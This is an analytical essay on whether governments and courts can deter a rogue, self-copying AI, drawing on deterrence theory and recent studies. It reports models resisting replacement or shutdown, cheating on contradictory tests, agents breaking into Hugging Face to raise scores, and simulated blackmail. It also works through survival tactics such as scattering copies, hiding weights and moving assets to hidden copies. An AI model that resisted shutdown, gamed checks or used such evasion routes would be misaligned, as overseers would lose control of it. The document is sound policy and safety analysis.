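International law forbids governments from punishing families or villages, even if some of these findings might suggest that doing so works. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits punishing people protected by the convention for offences they did not personally commit. It also bans collective penalties, and reprisals against protected people and their property. Additional Protocol II, which Russia has joined, bans collective punishments in civil wars too, and neither treaty makes an exception for punishments that are effective.

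Human rights organisations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that punitive demolitions are a war crime because they punish innocent relatives. Israeli officials rely on an exception in Article 53 of the same convention, which allows an occupying power to destroy property when military operations make it absolutely necessary. They also describe the purpose as deterrence rather than punishment. The court has repeatedly declined to interfere. But a demolition deters by making a family suffer for what one member did, so the stated purpose does not seem to change what is being done to the relatives.

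Eisenkot's warning about Lebanese villages raises a related problem, because a rocket launcher in a village does not make every house around it a military base. An army may attack the launcher itself if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

Lyall called the shelling in Chechnya morally abhorrent and a war crime under international and Russian law. He also warned campaigners that they could not always rely on their best practical argument, that such violence does not work.

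## Whether an AI running as many copies has anything to lose

A government that wants to hurt an armed group can usually find people the group's members care about, whether or not the law allows punishing them. It would have more trouble with a rogue AI, an AI system that no person or organisation controls, because such a system has no relatives or home village. It consists of running copies of one model and the model's weights, the file of numbers from which anyone with suitable hardware can start another copy.

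In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubted that a government could deter a capable AI outside human control. They argued that deterrence needs an opponent who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course to avoid them, and that such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives. They wrote that once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force "may lose effect".

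The three researchers wrote in one passage that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", and in another that it "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". The first claim is weaker and easier to defend. They also described the AI as "self-preserving". If it is, it has at least its own existence to lose and, unlike Schelling's unmanned vehicle, a reason to take account of a threat to end it. The harder part is carrying out that threat when the system is in many places at once.

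Generous and colleagues recommended watching for rogue AI, preparing teams to deal with it, and keeping defensive plans out of AI training data. None of these measures depends on threatening the AI. Keeping the plans secret could even undermine a threat, because a punishment can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it.

### The arithmetic of copies

AI models can already copy themselves from one machine to another without human help, as Air, Volkov and colleagues found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself many times, and a government attacks every server it can find. If each copy independently has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all n copies is 0.9ⁿ.

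| Number of copies | Chance of losing every copy | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 10 |

If the AI needs only one surviving copy to carry on, it cares about the chance of losing every copy, and the last column hardly matters to it. With a hundred copies, that chance is about one in 38,000. In the deterrence formula, it is q1, the probability of punishment after the forbidden act. Suppose the act is worth 10 to the AI, and it runs no risk if it complies. With ten copies, the threat works if the AI puts the loss of every copy at 29 or more. With a hundred, it would have to put that loss at about 376,000 or more.

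The government could try to attack more effectively, but it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each copy to have an even chance of destroying all hundred. Any survivors could also replace the lost copies. If they could double their number every week, ten would become a hundred in a little over three weeks.

A state with a hundred cities would lose ninety of them on average under the same attack, and no ruler would consider the survival of the other ten a success. Additional copies make this AI safer, whereas a government with more cities has more to lose. The copies are therefore more like Cold War missiles, which Schelling counted by how many would survive, than like cities.

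### Copies that share a weak point

The figure of 0.00003 holds only if the copies share nothing that an attacker could use, which is unlikely. The risk depends on how many separate places the copies rely on, and a hundred copies might run in only five data centres. If the government has a 0.9 chance of shutting down each data centre, and every copy inside goes down with it, the chance of losing all hundred rises to 0.59.

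The AI may also have rented all its servers from a single cloud provider, where an employee who notices the pattern could close every account in an afternoon. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single action reaches every copy at once, and that otherwise each copy's survival is independent of the others', as before. The chance of losing everything is then just over 1%, nearly 400 times what it would be without that shared risk. A government might therefore gain more by looking for something all the copies share than by getting slightly better at hunting them one by one. For instance, because the copies run the same weights, a trick that leads one to reveal itself may work on the others.

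A capable AI could reduce this risk by spreading its copies across companies and countries, or by storing its weights on an unpowered disk that does nothing to attract attention. But a person or another program would have to load those weights onto suitable hardware, so a hidden disk helps only if someone or something is left to do so.

The arithmetic also assumes that the AI cares only about having one survivor. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible, perhaps because its task had no natural end, would lose something with every server destroyed. If it valued each of a hundred servers at 1, it would lose 90 on average in the same attack, far more than the gain of 10. The threat would work against this AI but not the first, even though the servers and the attack are the same, because the two AIs value different things.

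### What an AI might value

An AI can value something in the sense that it acts to get or keep it, whether or not it feels anything. The usual argument that AI systems would value their own survival is that a system cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, trace this idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. On this account, survival is only a means to an end, so an AI has little reason to protect the copy making the decision if another copy, or even a different system, will pursue the same goal.

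The AI's goal might then be a better hostage than its servers. For example, an AI might be determined to raise a particular company's profits. A government that could not find a single copy of the AI could still find the company and threaten to close it if the AI did harm. Trager and Zagorcheva recommended much the same approach for deterring armed groups whose members did not fear death. The approach has the same limits here. The government has nothing to offer an AI whose goal is itself the harm, and it may not know the AI's goal. Generous and colleagues cite research in which models hid their true objectives.

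An AI's goal could be as ordinary as a better test score. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), the agents were looking for ways to improve their scores. Their evaluators could have threatened to cancel the score of any agent that broke in. That threat would have been closer to denial than to punishment, because it would have removed the gain from breaking in without taking anything the agents already had.

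What an AI would protect may also depend on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained different versions of five openly available models to use "I" to mean their weights, a single running process, a whole family of related models, or a goal or set of preferences. The training text defined each kind of self and when it would end, but included no wish to survive.

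Hao and Ho then told each model that a maintainer proposed to shut it down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. In one version the replacement was an identical copy already running elsewhere, and in the other it was an unrelated model that could do the job equally well.

| What the model had learned to call "I" | Approved shutdown if an identical copy took over | Approved shutdown if an unrelated model took over |
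|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 11% | 5% |

A model that identifies with its weights is close to the AI that needs only one survivor. It can give up any single copy, so a government would have to threaten all of them. A model that identifies with its own running process would lose what it is trying to protect if that process ended, even if ninety-nine identical copies survived elsewhere. In the earlier example, each of its copies faces a 0.9 chance of that loss, however many others there are. If each copy values the loss at 100 and the gain from the act at 10, the threat should deter every one of them. Running as many copies therefore protects an AI from threats only if its copies do not mind which of them survives.

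Some models might also protect other systems. Models trained to identify with their model family became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to retire the rest of the family. Hao and Ho also let models choose how to set up a more capable successor. Models without this kind of training made the successor a continuation of themselves in 4% of their answers, compared with 43 to 48% for those trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences. If a rogue AI cared about its successor in this way, the company building the successor would hold a hostage that the AI could not easily hide or replace.

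### How models respond to threats and to news of replacement

Current models often argue against being replaced. Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models a thousand scenarios in which a new AI system scored slightly better than an old one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. A model that based its answer only on the scores would give the same answer both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one.

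Thirteen of the 23 did this in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast and 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often brought up switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they were the new one. They did it most when the new system was less than two percentage points better. The rate fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model, which fits what Hao and Ho found about identical copies.

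These results are weaker evidence of a wish to survive than they first appear. A model playing the new system still argued for itself, even though it had nothing to lose because nobody had installed it yet. It may have sided with whichever system it was told it was. More reasoning also reduced the effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 69.8% of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and in 37.9% when it reasoned at length.

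Ozer and Nti tested what models did under threat, as well as what they said. They gave five models twenty small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. Some attempts included a threat of shutdown, and others a history of failure and criticism. The researchers expected both kinds of pressure to increase cheating.

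Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 68% of attempts without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and criticism, and 67% under the threat of shutdown. The threat seems to have made no difference. However, Ozer and Nti had planned to test the two kinds of pressure only in combination, and separated them afterwards. They suggest that a model may take an explicit threat as a sign that someone is testing it. If so, the threat was not credible, and the result does not show whether the models would have minded a real shutdown.

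Some models did respond to a higher chance of detection. When told in a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 75% of attempts instead of 97%. The rate for Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, fell from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models changed little or not at all. The note didn't mention punishment, so GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 may have been responding to the expectation that someone would read their changes rather than to anything they stood to lose.

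An instruction prevented cheating far better than either the threat or the auditor did. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the written specification took priority over a conflicting test, seven models made 280 attempts without cheating once. The models had apparently been unsure which of two instructions to follow. This is encouraging for companies whose models still follow instructions, but it would not help with a rogue AI, which by definition has stopped following them.

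In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest option in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, and then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts. This is a reason to be careful with tests that only ask a model what it would do. The results of Hao and Ho and of Migliarini and colleagues come from choices in imaginary situations, so they may not show whether a model facing deletion would accept it or try to prevent it.

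The wording of a test can also produce the fear it appears to detect. When seven models answered the dilemmas as themselves, they chose a shortcut once in 700 answers. When the researchers asked them to imagine having human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose one 64 times. With those instructions, a DeepSeek model took the shortcut in 25% of cases without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. It may have been following the instructions by imitating a frightened person.

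To test whether a threat can deter a model, an experimenter would have to threaten it with a believable loss if it commits a forbidden act, vary the chance of that loss, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. None of these three studies did that. They also tested models that their developers had trained and still controlled, and an escaped AI might differ from those models in ways that affect whether it can be deterred.

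### Whether compliance would save it

A rogue AI may be unable to save itself by complying. A company that discovered one of its models running without permission would probably want to delete every copy, even those that had done no harm. If the AI expects this, q0 is nearly as high as q1, as it was for Islamic State after the United States announced that it would destroy the group.

Threatening a model can make matters worse. Ozer and Nti cite an earlier experiment in which models facing replacement in a simulated workplace took harmful actions such as blackmail. If a model will be replaced whatever it does, it has less reason to hold back and some reason to fight.

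A government's promise to spare the AI, however sincere, would also have to protect what the AI wanted to preserve. Hao and Ho's results suggest that an AI that identified with its weights might agree to stop running if someone kept the file safe. One that identified with its current process would lose everything by accepting the same offer. An AI that cared only about its goal might agree to lose both its weights and its process but resist retraining, which could replace the goal.

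Another problem is that the copies may not act as one, because copies that start from the same weights can receive different information and reach different decisions. Suppose one of a hundred copies attacks a bank and the government deletes them all. The other ninety-nine may not have known about the attack, and staying out of trouble protected them no better than it protected the villagers whom Russian soldiers shelled at random in Chechnya. The government would do better to punish only the copy responsible, but identical copies would be hard to tell apart.

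This is less of a problem if the copies share a goal and can watch each other. A threat against all of them would then give each one a reason to restrain the rest, but also a reason to conceal the others' attacks. Which they did would depend partly on how well the government could discover attacks without their help.

### Servers that people also need

A government that found all the copies might still hesitate to destroy the machines they were running on, because people use those machines too. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered how the United States could respond on its own and at short notice to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He assumed that the AI imminently threatened humanity or the survival of the American government. He left out ways of deterring or coercing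 it, though he thought they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. His study is still useful for judging a threat against an AI, because the strength of the threat depends on how well the attack would work.

The most drastic option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics below. The strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States might need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect would be very uncertain, since a metal-sided building without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid might be more vulnerable, but people also depend on it.

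American nuclear weapons exploding overhead would also look to Russia or China like the start of a first strike, and either country might retaliate before anyone could explain. The resulting war, which neither side had intended, could destroy cities.

Vermeer also examined ways of shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. No single switch could do this, since even the system that turns website names into numerical addresses has twelve operators, nine of them based in the United States, and an AI could bypass it by using the numbers directly. A small number of buildings and undersea cables carry a very large share of international traffic, but data could take other routes if they failed. A successful shutdown would disrupt banks, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have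 to find and remove the copies without using the internet to organise the work.

All this affects whether the AI would believe a threat. If it can work out that carrying out the threat would hurt people more than it would hurt the AI, it has good reason to expect that they will not do so. This lowers q1, however many servers the government could destroy in principle. Eighteenth-century European monarchs had a similar reason for restraint, because they hoped to own the towns their armies could have burned. People already own the data centres and would also have to pay for the damage.

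Smaller threats are much more credible because carrying them out does less harm to whoever makes them. Vermeer thought that if authorities could identify specific targets, they would probably do better to use something less destructive, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. A company can often take an even smaller step, such as closing an account or wiping a single server. These measures could deter an AI that values each server, but one that needs only a single copy to survive would have little to fear from them.

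He also considered fighting the AI with other software. One program might spread from machine to machine and use up computing power the AI would otherwise use. Another might find and delete the AI's copies. Either could leave most of the hardware intact, and the deleting program might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only what it could scavenge. But these tools are speculative. To succeed, a deleting program might need as much independence as the AI, and its makers could then lose control of it too. If someone built one that worked and stayed under control, a threat to delete the AI would become more believable, because people could carry it out without wrecking their own infrastructure.

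### An AI that needs people

An AI may depend on shared infrastructure even more than people do. Its servers need electricity, cooling, and technicians to replace failed parts. The new parts come from factories with their own workers and suppliers. If all those people died, the AI would eventually stop running, even if nobody had found any of its copies.

Running as many copies would not protect an AI indefinitely if nobody replaced its servers. If a tenth of the remaining servers broke down each year, about 35% of the original number would still work after ten years and about 0.003% after a hundred. Hiding the copies in different countries would not help, because the servers would wear out in all of them. In practice, most would probably stop much sooner, when the power stations ran out of fuel or broke down.

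For an AI in this position, people are valuable in roughly the way a country is valuable to its ruler. If the AI killed everyone, it would almost certainly lose them (q1 is close to 1), and refraining would avoid that loss, at least from that cause. The loss does not depend on anyone carrying out a threat, so the usual doubts about retaliation do not arise.

An AI's need for people to maintain its machines protects humanity much less than it seems to. The AI would need far fewer than eight billion people to run power stations and chip factories, and that need would give it no reason to care how they lived. It could steal, extort or start a war without putting its maintenance at risk. If it cared little about the distant future and could finish what it wanted to do before the machines failed, the need for maintenance might not stop it even from killing everyone.

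People could also try to use their work as leverage. Technicians who kept a data centre running could refuse to repair it unless the AI behaved, and resume repairs once it did. Unlike bombing, a work stoppage can begin with one building and end without lasting damage, so the AI would have a reason to comply and some reason to believe that complying would help. But the technicians would have to know which machines the AI was using. They would also have to keep refusing as a group, and an AI with money could offer some of them large sums to return to work.

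Vermeer's scenario leaves out this dependence because he assumed that the AI could survive and function without human maintainers. That assumption was sensible for a study of the worst case, but it removes one of the few things that such an AI would clearly have to lose. How long the dependence lasts is partly a matter of robotics, since each power station or chip factory that can run without staff gives an AI slightly less reason to want people around.

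## Proposals to give AI systems or their owners something to lose

Several writers have proposed giving AI systems an identity, money or legal rights that someone could later take away, so that the systems have something to lose. This stake would be deliberate, unlike a rogue AI's need for human technicians, which nobody designed as a restraint. Cold War planners did not have to create a stake, because Soviet citizens already lived in cities. Each proposal would have the most difficulty restraining an AI that can copy itself to another server and abandon whatever people gave it.

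### A registered name and a physical home

One of the simplest proposals comes from the science-fiction writer David Brin's WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Every capable AI would have a registered name and keep a small core, which he called a "Soul Kernel", in the memory of one particular machine, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. Anyone considering doing business with the AI could query that machine to verify the AI's identity. Less capable systems would need a registered AI to vouch for them.

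This would give an AI the return address that computer viruses generally lack. Brin wanted a physical address because he expected future AI systems to forge purely digital identities. He also wanted AI systems to police each other, with rewards such as extra memory or processing power for exposing misconduct. He thought government agencies would be too slow, but rivals of similar ability might keep up. Such rewards would also give AI systems a reason to invent offences, much as Williamson's supplier might provoke a cancellation to keep the hostage. Brin left the design of the courts to others.

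The kernel itself is a poor hostage. Brin compared it to the driver's licence in a wallet, and a driver who loses his licence can still drive. People and other AI systems would refuse to deal with an AI that lost its kernel unless it found another trusted host or offered an improved version of itself. The AI therefore stands to lose its customers and suppliers.

Suppose such an AI copies itself to a server abroad to commit fraud. The copy has no kernel, so careful businesses turn it away. But its victims may not be careful, and a dealer in stolen passwords may prefer customers who cannot prove who they are. The AI would lose a great deal by leaving if it hoped to trade for years, but very little if it could finish what it wanted in a weekend. Brin wrote of his approach, "I don't know that it will work."

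### A company run by AI systems

A court can't take anything from an AI until it knows which AI did the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents visit him because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and the others insist they stayed within his instructions.

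Even a complete record of events would not settle whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes deters nobody. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything, so a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that which pair they resemble depends on what each copy has learned to call "I".

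Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable people would own it, but AI systems would run it using digital keys. The AI with the main key could spend the A-corp's money and issue narrower permissions, such as letting one AI copy spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with a valid key would legally be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not escape a claim by blaming a single copy.

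Their case for expecting this to deter an AI, which they call the resource constraint thesis, has four steps:

1. An AI pursuing any goal needs resources, above all computing power, because it cannot run without it.
2. If AI systems can lawfully hold resources only through A-corps, those running an A-corp depend on what it owns.
3. A court can confiscate those assets when the A-corp does harm.
4. The AI systems running it therefore have a reason to prevent the harm, even if they care nothing about the law.

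Arbel and colleagues treat an AI's need for resources as leverage over it. Their argument doesn't assume that an AI feels fear or enjoys owning things. An AI that manages a warehouse, for example, needs money for stock and for its own computing, so a large enough fine would stop its work. Writers on AI safety usually treat this need as a danger, since an AI may try to seize the resources it needs.

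The A-corp also deals with copies without anyone having to count them. In one example, one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the main key, it might let the other copy compare prices for cars to the airport, but would be foolish to let the other copy spend freely. A-corps whose managers trust the wrong copies should run out of money and close, so those that last should mostly be the ones whose members work towards the same goals. A penalty against the whole A-corp is therefore less arbitrary than shelling a Chechen village, because its managers can watch the other members and withdraw their permissions.

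Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disagreed with the AI's goals could take the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead pay its AI systems a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets as they liked. Without a salary, the AI needs the money only for its task. If it cares little whether the task succeeds, a fine hurts the owner but gives the AI little reason to change.

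There is also little evidence yet about how AI systems respond to such penalties. Arbel and colleagues built a website where readers can change the legal consequences in a scenario and see how language models' choices change. But those penalties are imaginary, and Ozer and Nti found that models do not always act as they say they would.

### An AI that leaves its company

An AI running an A-corp could secretly copy its weights to an outside server. Arbel and colleagues reply that weights in a folder are "more like DNA in a test tube" than a surviving agent, because the copy can do nothing until it has computing power. Without an A-corp, the copy would be "unbanked", and a company selling computing power would prefer a customer it could sue. Copies made inside the A-corp would use resources that the original could have used.

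This is a good argument about an AI that has to buy computing power from reputable companies. It is much weaker if the AI can steal computing power, and models can already hack into other machines and copy themselves there. An accomplice could also rent servers for the AI under his own name.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect the market to solve this by itself. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with that AI. Some AI systems will forge their credentials, some criminals will prefer AI partners that have none, and ordinary sellers may choose not to check carefully. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to register. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and those that did not might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

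The second duty may be more useful against an AI that has escaped. A cloud company has offices, bank accounts and managers who do not want to go to prison, and it cannot escape by copying itself. A government can therefore deter the company by threatening punishment, much as Turkey deterred Syria from sheltering the PKK. This makes it harder for the AI to rent servers, whether or not the AI itself fears punishment.

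An AI might also empty its A-corp before doing anything forbidden. Suppose the A-corp's assets are worth 100 to the AI, an attack would gain it 10, and a court would seize the assets after an attack with probability 0.9. The expected loss is 90, so the threat deters the attack. If the AI first moves 95 of the 100 to a hidden copy of itself, the expected loss falls to 4.5, which is less than the gain. Courts can sometimes reverse such transfers between people, but they have to find the assets first. The transfer might at least warn others of an attack, as an evacuation of Moscow would have.

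A more patient AI could behave well for years and turn against people only once it was strong enough to win, which researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp might bring this closer by helping the AI grow rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI with such plans would gather resources anyway, and that courts could more easily watch and confiscate those resources inside an A-corp. They add that a growing lawful income would make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profited from an orderly economy would have reason to help stop a rebel, and the methods they developed for checking their own subordinates might help people monitor A-corps too. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem.

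The point about visibility is persuasive. The point about income is less persuasive, because wealth raises what an AI could gain by rebelling as well as what it could lose. Hamas had more to lose once it governed Gaza, but governing also let it prepare a much larger attack. An AI that expected to defeat every government would not worry about a court order afterwards. Many A-corps might also run on the same few models, and if those models shared the rebel's goals, their A-corps could join it instead of helping to stop it.

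### Deposits, and agents that return under new names

Roman slave owners could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "digital peculium" for AI agents. An agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could operate, and people it harmed could claim against that money.

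Even if the AI does not care about losing a deposit, the money can compensate a victim, as the buyer's hostage compensated Williamson's supplier. A person who puts up the money also has a reason to choose the AI carefully and supervise it.

To deter an agent, the deposit has to be large compared with what the agent could gain. If an agent could steal $10,000 and investigators would catch it half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000, and it would have to be larger still if honest agents sometimes lost theirs. A business may be able to afford that for an AI that books flights, but no ordinary business could afford a deposit that matched what an AI might gain by taking over a country's banks.

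Leibo and colleagues also consider an AI with no owner. In their example, an AI earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could also seize the AI's capital or "arrest" its software. A ship is easier to hold, though, because there is only one of it and it has to come into port, while arresting one copy of a program may leave other copies running.

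Copying also undermines punishments that depend on an agent's record. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and obtain new credentials, as the people behind a failed company sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. Humans find this harder because they cannot easily change their bodies or all their relationships. In the deterrence formula, an agent's loss when it forfeits an identity can be little more than the price of a new one. If a new identity costs five dollars, the agent has almost no reason to protect the old one.

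Two proposals would make it harder for an agent to start again under a new identity. The first gives each agent a permanent, non-transferable identity, backed by money it would forfeit. Companies that supply the underlying models would check a list of sanctioned agents before providing service, and new agents from a sanctioned operator might begin on probation. The second lets an agent register only if supervisors, an organisation and perhaps its peers accept it. Those who accept it may also face penalties if it does harm, so a clone would have trouble finding anyone willing to take that risk.

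The second approach punishes supervisors for what an agent did. Unlike a family whose house is demolished, the supervisors would have accepted the duty to monitor the agent, and they could protect themselves by doing it well. But they might also hide an offence to avoid the penalty, as copies facing a shared threat might.

Neither approach gives much control over an AI that possesses its own weights. It can run them without a supplier's permission, and Leibo and colleagues assume that the suppliers are already under control. They also worry that poor people might sell their proof of being human to AI systems that want to evade sanctions. For agents that break the rules, they discuss reviving medieval outlawry, under which courts withdrew their protection from an offender. Other agents might then be free to seize the offender's assets. This could deter a registered agent with a good business,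 but an AI already operating without legal protection would have little left to lose.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages in their own right. If an AI's goals differed from those of the company that owns it, the company would normally switch it off or retrain it, and the law would support the company. They argue that threatening to punish such an AI for bad behaviour adds no deterrence, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

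They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. "Attack" here means any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
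| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI's payoffs are the same, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

A promise not to switch the AI off would not reliably solve this. People could not credibly commit to keeping it as AI systems became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at humans' expense. A contractual peace treaty would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on much smaller bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and a war would prevent any later ones.

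Suppose trade adds 2,500 to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 5,500 and a surprise attack 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this simple version, trade makes peace stable once each side trusts the other to keep it, though fear could still start a war, as it could lead Schelling's gunfighters to shoot.

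Threatening an AI system's future trade has an advantage over threatening its server, because the system cannot protect that trade by copying itself. If a war destroys the human economy, every copy loses the same trading partners. The advantage mostly disappears for a smaller crime, since a copy with a new name could go on trading. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to hold property, which would help in such cases by giving courts something to confiscate.

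All of this depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at every task. Suppose that an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could repair a machine in one hour. A technician who takes five hours and charges $200 still saves it $800, so the AI would rather hire the technician than do the repair itself. But the land and electricity people use might be worth more to the AI than their work, so it might still prefer taking those resources to trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they assume.

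*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI a right to own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The right might reassure an AI that it could survive by complying, which would lower q0. But because no court could take this property, it could not serve as a hostage. *Against Coercion* also leaves open how to count AI systems that can multiply. If every copy had the right, an AI could enlarge its claim by copying itself.

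### Whether the stake creates the self-interest

An AI with something to lose has a reason to protect it, possibly from its own users. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that fines and prison work on people because people value money and freedom. AI agents do not value either by default, and Kolt warns that training them to do so could backfire.

Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argued that an AI programmed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. For example, an assistant that wanted to increase its own balance would have a reason to recommend whichever hotel paid it a commission. Kolt is also concerned that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off, which is one of the main ways of stopping it from doing harm. He adds that many failures come from incompetence. The risk of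 losing money would not help a customer-service AI understand a refund policy it had misunderstood.

Defenders of A-corps can reply that they are not creating self-interest, because AI systems already pursue goals and need resources to achieve them. Whether this answers Kolt depends on the AI. If it already has goals of its own and would resist shutdown to achieve them, a stake gives people some influence over it. If it does what its users ask and wants nothing for itself, training it to value a bank account creates a problem it did not have. Kolt found only limited evidence of self-interest in the agents he wrote about, though he noted that it was growing. A company may not know which kind of AI it has, and a policy for all AI systems would cover both.

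A-corps could also encourage self-interest in AI systems without anyone intending it. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps whose AI systems care about the company to outcompete the rest. They see an advantage in this, because an AI that identified with its A-corp might not mind people switching off a single copy of it. But it might mind very much if a court tried to dissolve the A-corp, which is the punishment meant to restrain it.

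An experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, gives some support to this worry. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the related fear that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. It argues that courts already balance competing rights, and that with fair procedures the law would allow an off-switch even for an AI that had rights. Legal permission to switch an AI off does not address Kolt's concern about what the AI would do to prevent it. Fair procedures might still help a little, because an AI that expected a hearing would have more reason to believe that good behaviour could save it, at least if it expected to win.

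Giving the owner something to lose avoids much of the difficulty. If a company has to deposit $1 million before releasing an AI agent, it has a reason to test and monitor the agent, even if the agent values nothing. The law has long treated companies this way. This approach works only while the company can still control the AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threatening the people behind an AI targets governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

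Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The rival might be able to use it to disarm everyone else, or might lose control of it, in which case everyone might suffer. They thought that such projects were relatively easy to sabotage and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the leading AI powers' position. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommended that governments build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and make clear how they would escalate.

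MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but McNamara threatened to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's project to stop it from getting what it wants. This is mainly deterrence by denial. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating. Because Israel could destroy the reactor, it did not need to threaten the people of Baghdad.

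Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, trying to build it costs 20, and the project has a 50% chance of success. On average, the attempt is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If rivals would wreck nine out of ten such projects, the chance of success falls to 5% and the attempt is worth 5 − 20 = −15. The government gives up even though nobody has threatened to take something it already has. Losing large data centres would also be a punishment, because they are expensive and do other work, but the threat could succeed without that.

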